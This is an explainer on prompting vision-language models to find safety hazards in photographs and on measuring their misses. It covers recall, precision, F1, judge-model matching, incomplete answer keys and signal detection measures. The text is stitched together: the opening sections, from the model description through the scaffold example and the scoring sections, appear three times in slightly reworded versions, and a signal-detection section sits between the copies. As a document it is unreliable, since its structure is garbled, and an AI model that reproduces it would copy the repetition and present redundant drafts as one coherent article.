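# Prompting vision-language models to report hazards: explicit criteria, rankings and explanations

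## How a model is asked to find hazards, and how misses are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can send it a photograph of a kitchen and ask, "Is anything here dangerous?", and it might reply that a towel is too close to the burner. Companies and researchers want to use VLMs to inspect building sites, laboratories, homes and roads, but the models often leave out dangers that are plainly visible in the picture. Much of the work on preventing this concerns the prompt, the text sent with the image, because anyone can rewrite a prompt in a minute without retraining the model.

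In most VLMs, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those numbers into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the picture, the prompt and the answer so far. No step guarantees that the answer covers the whole picture.

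### Why use a VLM for inspection

Building sites have had the most attention because so many workers die on them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,034 construction workers died on the job in the United States in 2024, more than in any other private industry. Workers also often miss around 40% of the hazards on site, according to studies cited in *Prompt to Protection* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025).

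Older software for this job combines detectors, which recognise hard hats, workers or machines, with hand-written rules, such as a minimum distance between a person and an excavator. Every new kind of hazard needs new labelled pictures and a new rule. With a VLM, the inspector can instead describe the new hazard in a sentence. The model also receives the whole scene at once, which matters when a hazard depends on how objects are placed, such as a ladder leaning on a door. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) argues that, in industrial workplaces, an isolated object is often not enough to judge a hazard by.

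Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with an answer key) for several of these settings. For *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models move through simulated homes and report hazards. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about indoor scenes, mostly homes but also a few laboratories, garages and staircases. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) contains 500 images of roads in Bangladesh.

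*ConstructAI* describes a system already in use that monitors power-grid construction through cameras and flags rule violations. According to NYU's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer*, hundreds of building sites use DroneDeploy's Safety AI, which detects violations of US safety rules "with 95% accuracy". That figure is hard to interpret on its own. If 5 photographs in 100 show a violation, a program that never reports anything is also 95% accurate. An inspector needs to know how many of the real hazards the system found and how many of its warnings were wrong, and accuracy gives neither. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) cites a test on real site photographs in which another commercial safety agent missed 28% of the hazards.

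### One scaffold, two prompts

Imagine a photograph of a scaffold against a brick house. A safety expert studies it and lists five hazards:

1. The top platform has no guardrail on its left side.
2. A stack of loose bricks sits at the edge of the middle platform, above a footpath.
3. One foot of the scaffold rests on a broken paving slab.
4. An extension cable runs through a puddle.
5. The worker on the ground has no hard hat.

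The simplest way to use a VLM here is to send it the photograph and ask, "What hazards do you see?" This is an open instruction, meaning that it asks the model to report everything relevant. Chaudhary and colleagues used a similar one as their baseline. They told each model that it was a construction safety expert, then sent every image with the line "Identify all potential safety hazards for the construction activity in this image."

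A narrow task covers only one target. In the excavator study, Zhou asked whether the visible worker was close enough for the machine to strike them, and the model had to answer HAZARD or SAFE. A similar prompt about the scaffold, such as "Is everyone wearing a hard hat?", could get a correct answer that leaves four hazards unmentioned because the prompt didn't cover them.

A full prompt keeps the open instruction and adds requirements. The version below has four parts, each with a letter.

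| Part | Wording for the scaffold photograph |
|---|---|
| C, criteria | "Check these points: guardrails on open edges; loose objects at height; firm footing; electrical cables; protective equipment. Report any other danger as well." |
| D, description and format | "First describe the people, equipment and materials and where each one is. Then fill in one entry per hazard, with the fields *hazard* and *location*." |
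| E, explanation | "For each hazard, explain what in the image shows it and how it could injure someone." |
| R, ranking | "Put the hazards in order, the most dangerous first." |

Part C puts explicit criteria into the prompt. Its five categories fit the expert's list rather well, but real lists fit less neatly. Part D combines a written description with an output schema, a fixed set of fields that the answer must fill. Developers often ask for the answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The description in D also encourages the model to write out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought.

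If a model finds more hazards with the full prompt than with the bare one, an ablation can show which part of the prompt helped. An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one part and keeps the rest the same, such as running the full prompt with and without C. Yao and colleagues ablated their models' abilities, but not the wording of the prompt. They first removed the ability to walk, then also the ability to turn the camera. GPT-5.5's F1 score (defined below) fell from 30.8 to 28.4 and then to 23.0, so for that model turning the camera mattered more than walking.

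Many prompt studies are not ablations in this sense. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bare prompt with one that added a chart of ten energy sources from safety training, and with a third that added background on accidents, three worked examples and an instruction to describe the scene first. The comparison can show that the longest prompt did best, but not how much each addition contributed.

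### Hits, misses and false alarms

For the scaffold, the bare prompt might produce an answer that lists a missing guardrail, a cable lying in water, a worker without a hard hat, and a gas cylinder near the wall. The photograph contains no gas cylinder. Comparing this answer with the expert's list gives three counts.

- A true positive is a reported hazard that is really present. There are 3.
- A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported hazard that the image does not support. There is 1, the cylinder.
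- A missed hazard, or false negative, is visible in the image and absent from the report. There are 2, the bricks and the broken slab.

Recall is the share of the hazards present that the model reports, here 3/5 = 0.60. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 0.40. Precision is the share of the reported hazards that are really present, here 3/4 = 0.75. A model can raise recall at the expense of precision, or the reverse. If it lists everything that could conceivably go wrong on a scaffold, its recall approaches 1 but its precision drops sharply. If it names only the missing guardrail, it has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.20.

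F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model needs both to be high to get a good F1. F1 also weights them equally, which is questionable when a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to check. For tasks with a fixed set of answer classes, such as "safe", "restricted" and "unsafe", some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

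Recall also depends on how a study combines results from different photographs. Suppose a second photograph has one hazard and the model finds it. Pooling the counts gives a recall of 4/6, or 0.67. Averaging the two photographs' recalls gives (0.60 + 1.00)/2 = 0.80. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged over images, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a study that pools.

On HomeSafeBench, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached an F1 of 34.7 out of 100, while a human inspector reached 98.0 on a sample of 50 of the 1,000 tasks. Most models had much higher precision than recall. GLM-5V-Turbo, for example, had a precision of 58.9 and a recall of 17.8, so most of its reports were right, but it missed more than four in five hazards. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with a precision of 30.4 and a recall of 31.2. The models had to explore a simulated home, so a miss could also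 mean that they never looked in the right direction, which can't be the reason when a model is given a single photograph.

### Matching a report to the expert's list

All of these counts depend on deciding whether a sentence in the report refers to an item on the list. The expert wrote "no guardrail on its left side", and the model might write "workers on the upper level could fall off the open edge". A person would match the two at once, but a program that compares words would not. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) describes how word overlap gives low scores to paraphrases like this one and high scores to pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "no". The second mistake is more alarming in a hazard report, because "the platform has a guardrail" would count as nearly the same finding as "the platform has no guardrail".

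Researchers therefore often have another language model, called a judge, do the matching. Yao and colleagues published their matching prompt in full. Their judge, GPT-5.5, receives a list of reported hazards and a list of true ones. Both lists give each hazard's type and the objects involved, and the true list also gives its location. For every reported hazard, the judge must return either the number of one true hazard or "null". To match, two hazards must have the same or clearly equivalent types, and their objects must be the same, closely related or visually similar. For example, "hair product" may match "deodorant" if the picture shows a small plastic bottle. If the types match but the objects are clearly different, the judge must return no match.

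Each report can match at most one true hazard, and each true hazard at most one report. If the answer about the scaffold mentions "no railing on the top platform" and, two lines later, "risk of falling from the top platform", only one of the two can match hazard 1. The other counts as a false alarm, even though it is true. A prompt that makes the model wordier can therefore lower precision even if the model invents no hazards. A vague report such as "The scaffold looks unsafe" might deserve partial credit for three of the five items, but it can get credit for at most one.

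The strictness of the matching can change the result a lot. Yao and colleagues also computed a lenient score that compares only the number of hazards in each category. If the model reports tools about to slide off the top platform, but the real danger is the bricks on the middle one, its answer counts as a correct falling-object hazard under the lenient score but not under the strict one. On the same answers, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's F1 was 55.8 under the lenient rule and 34.7 under the strict one, and GPT-5.5's was 50.6 and 30.8. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from their scoring.

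The judge also makes mistakes. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026), a human annotator checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts on whether an answer had identified the hazards correctly, and agreed with 91.0% of them. That is good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but 18 disagreements in 200 could easily hide a difference of three or four points between two prompts. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse. Yu and colleagues trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on their hazard data and had several judges mark its free-text answers before and after. Scores rose by 10.4 points when GPT-4o marked the answers and by 2.4 when human evaluators did. If a judge gives higher marks to a certain style of answer, any prompt that produces that style will seem to work.

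### When the expert's list is incomplete

The scaffold expert may have missed a hazard. If the ladder is not tied at the top, and the model reports that instead of the imaginary gas cylinder in the earlier answer, the score stays the same, with 3 true positives, 1 false alarm and a precision of 0.75, because the ladder is not on the expert's list. With the ladder added to the list, precision would be 4/4 and recall 4/6, or 0.67. The scoring cannot distinguish a model that invents hazards from one that notices hazards the expert missed.

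Answer keys are often incomplete even for much simpler tasks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a re-check of four well-known image collections whose annotators only had to mark every object of certain kinds, such as cars and pedestrians. The corrected labels reduced the share of unlabeled objects by 50% to 72%. Annotators of the disaster photographs that Giano and colleagues used had also left out labels for things that were in the picture, so accurate captions counted as false positives.

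Hazards are harder to list than cars, since people disagree about what is dangerous enough to mention. Chaudhary and colleagues had a comparatively strong list, made by 17 construction professionals who discussed 16 photographs and identified 120 hazards. For *BD-HazardVLM*, one undergraduate labelled each image and two reviewers checked the labels. The paper therefore advises reading scores on matters such as severity as agreement with those labels rather than with a single correct answer. I expect disagreement about what to list to affect the scores of thorough prompts most, because they produce the most reports beyond the obvious ones. Showing the reports that match nothing on the list to an expert who does not know which prompt produced them, and correcting the list before scoring, would partly solve this.

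## How a model is asked to find hazards, and how misses are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Is anything here dangerous?", it might reply that a towel is too close to the burner. Companies and researchers want to use such models to inspect building sites, laboratories, homes and roads, but the answers often leave out dangers that are plainly visible in the picture. Much of the work on preventing these omissions concerns the prompt, the text sent with the image, because anyone can rewrite it in a minute without retraining the model.

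In most VLMs, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those numbers into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the picture, the prompt and the answer so far. No step in this process guarantees that the answer covers the whole picture.

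### Why use a VLM for inspection

Building sites have had the most attention because so many workers die on them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,034 American construction workers died in 2024, more than in any other private industry. Workers also often miss around 40% of the hazards on site, according to studies cited in *Prompt to Protection* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025).

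Older hazard-detection software combines detectors, which recognise hard hats, workers or machines, with hand-written rules, such as a minimum distance between a person and an excavator. Every new kind of hazard needs new labelled pictures and a new rule. With a VLM, the inspector can describe the new hazard in a sentence. The model also receives the whole scene at once, which matters when an object is a hazard only because of what is around it, such as a ladder leaning on a door. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) argues that in industrial workplaces, an isolated object is often not enough to judge a hazard by.

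Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with an answer key) for several of these settings. In *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), models move through simulated homes and report hazards. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about indoor scenes, mostly homes, with a few laboratories, garages and staircases. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) contains 500 images of roads in Bangladesh.

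*ConstructAI* describes a system already in use that monitors power-grid construction through cameras and flags rule violations. According to NYU's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer*, hundreds of building sites use tools such as DroneDeploy's Safety AI, which detect violations of US safety rules "with 95% accuracy". An inspector needs to know how many of the real hazards a system found and how many of its warnings were wrong, and an accuracy figure gives neither. If 5 photographs in 100 show a violation, a program that never reports anything is also 95% accurate. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) cites a test on real site photographs in which a commercial safety agent missed 28% of the hazards.

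### One scaffold, two prompts

Imagine a photograph of a scaffold against a brick house. A safety expert studies it and lists five hazards:

1. The top platform has no guardrail on its left side.
2. A stack of loose bricks sits at the edge of the middle platform, above a footpath.
3. One foot of the scaffold rests on a broken paving slab.
4. An extension cable runs through a puddle.
5. The worker on the ground has no hard hat.

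The simplest way to find hazards with a VLM is to send it the photograph and ask, "What hazards do you see?" This is an open instruction, a request to report everything relevant with no narrower target. Chaudhary and colleagues used a similar prompt as their baseline. They told each model that it was a construction safety expert and then sent every image with the line "Identify all potential safety hazards for the construction activity in this image."

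A narrow task is a request about a single target. In the excavator study, Zhou asked whether the visible worker was close enough to the machine to be at risk, and the model had to answer only HAZARD or SAFE. A model could answer a similar prompt for the scaffold ("Is everyone wearing a hard hat?") correctly and still leave four hazards unmentioned, because it wasn't asked about them.

A full prompt keeps the open instruction and adds requirements. The version below has four parts, each with a letter.

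| Part | Wording for the scaffold photograph |
|---|---|
| C, criteria | "Check these points: guardrails on open edges; loose objects at height; firm footing; electrical cables; protective equipment. Report any other danger as well." |
| D, description and format | "First describe the people, equipment and materials and where each one is. Then fill in one entry per hazard, with the fields *hazard* and *location*." |
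| E, explanation | "For each hazard, explain what in the image shows it and how it could injure someone." |
| R, ranking | "Put the hazards in order, the most dangerous first." |

Part C puts explicit criteria into the prompt. Its five categories fit the expert's list rather well, though real lists fit less neatly. Part D combines a written description with an output schema, a fixed set of fields that the answer must fill. Developers often ask for the answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers call it chain-of-thought.

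If the full prompt finds more hazards than the bare one, an ablation is needed to show which part helped. An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one part and keeps the rest the same, such as running the full prompt with and without C. Yao and colleagues did this with their models' abilities, but not with the prompt's wording. They removed the ability to walk, and then also the ability to turn the camera. GPT-5.5's score fell from 30.8 to 28.4 and then to 23.0, so turning the camera mattered more than walking for that model.

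Many prompt studies are not ablations in this sense. Chaudhary and colleagues compared a bare prompt with one that added a chart of ten energy sources from safety training, and with a longer one that also added background on accidents, worked examples and an instruction to describe the scene first. Such a comparison can show that the longest prompt did best, but not how much each addition contributed.

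### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that, given the bare prompt and the scaffold photograph, the model reports a missing guardrail, a cable lying in water, a worker without a hard hat, and a gas cylinder near the wall. The photograph contains no gas cylinder. Comparing the answer with the expert's list gives the following counts.

- A true positive is a reported hazard that is really present. There are 3.
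- A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported hazard that the image does not support. There is 1, the cylinder.
- A missed hazard, or false negative, is visible in the image and absent from the report. There are 2, the bricks and the broken slab.

Recall is the share of the hazards present that the model reports, here 3/5 = 0.60. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 0.40. Precision is the share of the reported hazards that are present, here 3/4 = 0.75. A model can raise either recall or precision at the expense of the other. If it lists everything that could conceivably go wrong on a scaffold, recall approaches 1 but precision falls sharply. Naming only the missing guardrail gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.20.

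F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model needs both to be high to get a good F1. F1 treats the two as equally important, which is questionable when a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to check. For tasks with a fixed set of answer classes, such as "safe", "restricted" and "unsafe", some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

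A study can calculate recall across photographs by pooling the counts or by averaging each photograph's recall. Suppose a model finds three of five hazards in one photograph and the only hazard in a second. Pooling gives a recall of 4/6, or 0.67, while averaging gives (0.60 + 1.00)/2 = 0.80. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged over images, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a study that pools.

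On HomeSafeBench, the best off-the-shelf model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached an F1 of 34.7 out of 100, while a human inspector reached 98.0 on a sample of 50 of the 1,000 tasks. Most models had much higher precision than recall. GLM-5V-Turbo, for example, had a precision of 58.9 and a recall of 17.8, so most of its reports were right, but it missed more than four hazards in five. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with a precision of 30.4 and a recall of 31.2. The models had to explore a simulated home, so a miss could also mean that the model never looked in the right direction. This can't explain a miss when the model is given a single photograph.

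### Matching a report to the expert's list

All of these counts depend on deciding whether a sentence in the report refers to an item on the list. The expert wrote "no guardrail on its left side", and the model might write "workers on the upper level could fall off the open edge". A program that compares words would miss this match, which a person sees at once. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) reports that word overlap gives a low score to paraphrases like this one and a high score to pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation. The second problem is more alarming in a hazard report, because "the platform has a guardrail" would count as nearly the same finding as "the platform has no guardrail".

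Researchers therefore often give the matching to another model, called a judge. Yao and colleagues published their matching prompt in full. Their judge, GPT-5.5, receives a list of reported hazards and a list of true ones. Each entry gives the hazard type and the objects involved, and the true hazards also have a location. For every reported hazard, the judge must return either the number that identifies the matching true hazard or "null" if there is no match. Both the type and the objects have to match. The type must be the same or clearly equivalent, and the objects must be the same, closely related or visually similar. For example, "hair product" may match "deodorant" if both could describe the same small plastic bottle.

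Each report can match at most one true hazard, and each true hazard at most one report. If the answer about the scaffold mentions both "no railing on the top platform" and "risk of falling from the top platform", only one of the two can match hazard 1. The other counts as a false alarm, even though it is true. A prompt that makes the model wordier can therefore lower precision even if the model invents no hazards. A vague report such as "The scaffold looks unsafe" touches on several of the five items but can get credit for at most one.

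Stricter matching can lower a model's score substantially. Yao and colleagues also computed a lenient score that compares only the number of hazards in each category. If the model reports tools about to slide off the top platform, but the real danger is the bricks on the middle one, it gets credit for a falling-object hazard under the lenient score and no credit under the strict one. On the same answers, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's F1 fell from 55.8 under lenient scoring to 34.7 under strict scoring, and GPT-5.5's fell from 50.6 to 30.8. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from their scoring.

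The judge also makes mistakes. In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026), a human annotator checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts on whether an answer identified hazards correctly, and agreed with 91.0% of them. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but 18 disagreements in 200 could easily hide a difference of three or four points between two prompts. Errors that all go in the same direction are worse. After Yu and colleagues trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on their hazard data, its free-text answers improved by 10.4 points when GPT-4o judged them and by 2.4 when humans did. If a judge favours a certain style of answer, any prompt that produces that style will seem to work.

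### When the expert's list is incomplete

The scoring cannot distinguish an invented hazard from a real one that the expert missed. Suppose the scaffold expert overlooked a ladder that isn't tied at the top, and the model reports it in place of the imaginary gas cylinder from the earlier answer. The model still gets 3 true positives and 1 false alarm, for a precision of 0.75. If the ladder were added to the expert's list, precision would be 4/4 and recall would be 4/6, or 0.67.

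Incomplete answer keys are common even for much simpler tasks. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a re-check of well-known image collections whose labels only had to mark certain kinds of objects. Correcting the labels lowered the share of missing objects by 50% to 72%. In the disaster photographs that Giano and colleagues worked with, annotators had left things in the picture unlabeled, so accurate captions counted as false positives.

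Hazards are harder to list than objects because people disagree about what is dangerous enough to mention. Chaudhary and colleagues had a comparatively strong list, made by 17 construction professionals who discussed 16 photographs and identified 120 hazards. For *BD-HazardVLM*, one of four undergraduates labelled each image, and two of the four then reviewed all 500, including those they had labelled themselves. The paper therefore advises treating scores on matters such as severity as measures of agreement with those labels, not with a single correct answer. The problem probably affects thorough prompts most, because they produce the most reports beyond the obvious ones. A partial remedy is to show the reports that match nothing on the list to an expert who does not know which prompt produced them, and to correct the list before scoring.

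### Finding more, or answering "hazard" more readily

A prompt can raise recall by helping the model tell dangerous conditions from harmless ones, or by making it readier to call anything a hazard. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study human observers, separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer who has some amount of evidence in each case and reports a signal whenever that evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence in hazard cases and the evidence in harmless ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means the model needs a lot of evidence before it reports a hazard, and a negative c means it needs little.

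Measuring this takes a count of harmless cases, which an open report does not supply: nobody can say how many hazards the model could have invented and did not. Yes/no questions solve the problem. Take 200 questions about scaffold photographs, of the form "Is the footing unsafe?", where the right answer is yes for 100 and no for the other 100. The hit rate H is the share of the real hazards to which the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the harmless cases to which it answers yes. (F is not one minus precision, which is a share of the model's reports.) Then

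d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Here are two prompts on those 200 questions.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H (recall) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| z(H) | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.44 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Criterion c | +0.64 | −0.20 |
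| Precision | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Prompt B finds 30 more hazards than prompt A and has a clearly better F1, but d′ is the same. The model distinguishes hazards from harmless conditions no better under B; it answers "hazard" more readily, which also produces 23 more false alarms. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a d′ of 1.0 with 69% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on yes cases and the accuracy on no cases) and a d′ of 2.0 with 84%, so both prompts are mediocre. B may still be the better choice for an inspector who especially wants to avoid misses, but that is a judgement about how serious each kind of error is.

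In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou rebuilt a system that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. It marked 10 of 37 unsafe buildings as unsafe and raised no false alarms on the 28 safe ones. This gives a d′ (ability to tell unsafe buildings from safe ones) of 1.52 and a c (reluctance to mark a building unsafe) of +1.35, which is very high. Zhou then altered the model's internal activity along a direction he had linked to fear in unrelated pictures. Recall rose from 27.0% to 75.7%, while c fell by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49. The model caught more unsafe buildings because it marked buildings unsafe more readily, even though it became worse at telling them from safe ones.

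## How a model is asked to find hazards, and how misses are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can send it a photograph of a kitchen and ask "Is anything here dangerous?", and it might report that a towel is too close to the burner. Companies and researchers want to use such models to inspect building sites, laboratories, homes and roads, but the answers often omit dangers that are plainly visible in the picture. Much of the work on preventing these omissions concerns the prompt, which is the text sent with the image, because anyone can rewrite it quickly without retraining the model.

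In most VLMs, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts those numbers into the form a language model uses for input words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, basing each token on the picture, the prompt and the answer so far. No step guarantees that the answer covers the whole picture.

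### Why use a VLM for inspection

Building sites have had the most attention because so many workers die on them. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,034 construction workers died on the job in the United States in 2024, more than in any other private industry. Workers also often miss around 40% of the hazards on site, according to studies cited in *Prompt to Protection* (Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues, 2025).

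Older hazard-detection software combines detectors, which recognise hard hats, workers or machines, with hand-written rules, such as a minimum distance between a person and an excavator. Every new kind of hazard needs new labelled pictures and a new rule. With a VLM, the inspector can describe the new hazard in a sentence. The model also receives the whole scene at once, which matters because a ladder, for example, may be a hazard only when it leans on a door. *SafeSceneReason* (2026) argues that in industrial workplaces an isolated object is often not enough to judge a hazard by.

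Researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with an answer key) for several of these settings. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) has models move through simulated homes and report hazards. *TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about indoor scenes, mostly homes, with a few laboratories, garages and staircases. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) covers roads in Bangladesh with 500 images.

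*ConstructAI* describes a system already in use that monitors power-grid construction through cameras and flags rule violations. According to NYU's *How generative AI could help make construction sites safer*, hundreds of building sites use tools such as DroneDeploy's Safety AI, which detect violations of US safety rules "with 95% accuracy". That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if 5 photographs in 100 show a violation, a program that never reports anything is also 95% accurate. An inspector also needs to know how many of the real hazards the system found and how many of its warnings were wrong. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) cites a test on real site photographs in which a commercial safety agent missed 28% of the true hazards.

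### One scaffold, two prompts

Imagine a photograph of a scaffold against a brick house. A safety expert studies it and lists five hazards:

1. The top platform has no guardrail on its left side.
2. A stack of loose bricks sits at the edge of the middle platform, above a footpath.
3. One foot of the scaffold rests on a broken paving slab.
4. An extension cable runs through a puddle.
5. The worker on the ground has no hard hat.

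The simplest way to use a VLM is to send it the photograph and ask, "What hazards do you see?" This is an open instruction, a request to report everything relevant with no narrower target. Chaudhary and colleagues used a similar prompt as their baseline. They told each model that it was a construction safety expert and sent every image with the line "Identify all potential safety hazards for the construction activity in this image."

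A narrow task is a request about one target. In the excavator study, Zhou asked whether the visible worker was close enough to the machine to be at risk, and the model had to answer only HAZARD or SAFE. A model could answer a similar prompt about the scaffold ("Is everyone wearing a hard hat?") correctly and still leave four hazards unmentioned, because the prompt didn't cover them.

A full prompt keeps the open instruction and adds requirements. The version below has four parts, each with a letter.

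| Part | Wording for the scaffold photograph |
|---|---|
| C, criteria | "Check these points: guardrails on open edges; loose objects at height; firm footing; electrical cables; protective equipment. Report any other danger as well." |
| D, description and format | "First describe the people, equipment and materials and where each one is. Then fill in one entry per hazard, with the fields *hazard* and *location*." |
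| E, explanation | "For each hazard, explain what in the image shows it and how it could injure someone." |
| R, ranking | "Put the hazards in order, the most dangerous first." |

Part C puts explicit criteria into the prompt. Its five categories happen to fit the expert's list fairly well, but real lists fit less neatly. Part D combines a written description with an output schema, which is a fixed set of fields that the answer must fill. Developers often ask for the output in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Researchers use the term chain-of-thought when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

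If the full prompt finds more hazards than the bare one, an ablation is needed to show which part helped. An ablation adds or removes one part and keeps the rest the same, for example by comparing the full prompt with and without C. Yao and colleagues ablated their models' abilities rather than the wording of the prompt. They removed the ability to walk, and then the ability to turn the camera as well. GPT-5.5's score fell from 30.8 to 28.4 and then to 23.0, so the view controls mattered more than walking for that model.

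Many prompt studies are not ablations in this sense. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their bare prompt with one that added a chart of ten energy sources from safety training, and with a longer one that also added background on accidents, worked examples and an instruction to describe the scene first. Such a comparison can show that the longest prompt did best, but not how much each addition contributed.

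### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the model, given the bare prompt, reports a missing guardrail, a cable lying in water, a worker without a hard hat, and a gas cylinder near the wall in the scaffold photograph. The photograph contains no gas cylinder. Comparing the answer with the expert's list gives the following counts.

- A true positive is a reported hazard that is really present. There are 3.
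- A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported hazard that the image does not support. There is 1, the cylinder.
- A missed hazard, or false negative, is visible in the image and absent from the report. There are 2, the bricks and the broken slab.

Recall is the share of the hazards present that the model reports, here 3/5 = 0.60. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 0.40. Precision is the share of the reported hazards that are really present, here 3/4 = 0.75. Raising either recall or precision can lower the other. If a model lists everything that could conceivably go wrong on a scaffold, its recall approaches 1 but its precision becomes very low. If it names only the missing guardrail, its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.20.

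F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model needs both to be high to get a good score. F1 gives them equal weight, which is questionable where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm takes a minute to check. For tasks with a fixed set of classes, such as "safe", "restricted" and "unsafe", some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

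Recall also depends on how results from different photographs are combined. Suppose a second photograph has one hazard and the model finds it. Pooling the counts gives a recall of 4/6, or 0.67, while averaging the two photographs' recalls gives (0.60 + 1.00)/2 = 0.80. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged over photographs, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a study that pools the counts.

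On HomeSafeBench, the best off-the-shelf model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached an F1 of 34.7 out of 100, while a human inspector reached 98.0 on a sample of 50 of the 1,000 tasks. Most models had much higher precision than recall. GLM-5V-Turbo had a precision of 58.9 and a recall of 17.8, so most of its reports were right, but it missed more than four in five hazards. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with a precision of 30.4 and a recall of 31.2. The models had to explore a simulated home to find the hazards, so they could also miss one because they never looked in the right direction, which can't happen when a model is given a single photograph.

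### Matching a report to the expert's list

All of these counts depend on deciding whether a sentence in the report refers to an item on the list. For example, the expert wrote "no guardrail on its left side", and the model might write "workers on the upper level could fall off the open edge". A person would see that these describe the same hazard, but a program that compares words would not. *Theia* (Giano, Severini and colleagues, 2026) reports that word overlap gives low scores to paraphrases like this one and high scores to pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation. The second error is more serious in a hazard report, because "the platform has a guardrail" would count as nearly the same finding as "the platform has no guardrail".

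Researchers therefore often have another model, called a judge, do the matching. Yao and colleagues published their matching prompt in full. Their judge, GPT-5.5, receives a list of reported hazards and a list of true ones. Each entry gives the hazard type and the objects involved, and the true ones also have a location. For every reported hazard, the judge must return the number of one matching true hazard, or "null" if there is no match. The types must be the same or clearly equivalent, and the objects must be the same, closely related or visually similar. For example, "hair product" may match "deodorant" if both could describe the same small plastic bottle.

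Matching is one to one, so each report can match at most one true hazard, and each true hazard at most one report. If the answer about the scaffold lists both "no railing on the top platform" and "risk of falling from the top platform", only one of them can match hazard 1. The other counts as a false alarm, although it is true. A prompt that makes the model wordier can therefore lower precision even if the model invents no hazards. A vague report such as "The scaffold looks unsafe" touches on several of the five items but can get credit for at most one.

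Stricter matching can lower a model's score considerably. Yao and colleagues also computed a lenient score that compares only the number of hazards in each category. If the model reports tools about to slide off the top platform, but the real danger is the bricks on the middle one, the answer counts as a correct falling-object hazard under the lenient score but not under the strict one. On the same answers, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's F1 was 55.8 with lenient scoring and 34.7 with strict scoring, while GPT-5.5's F1 scores were 50.6 and 30.8. A 20-point gap between two studies may therefore come entirely from their scoring.

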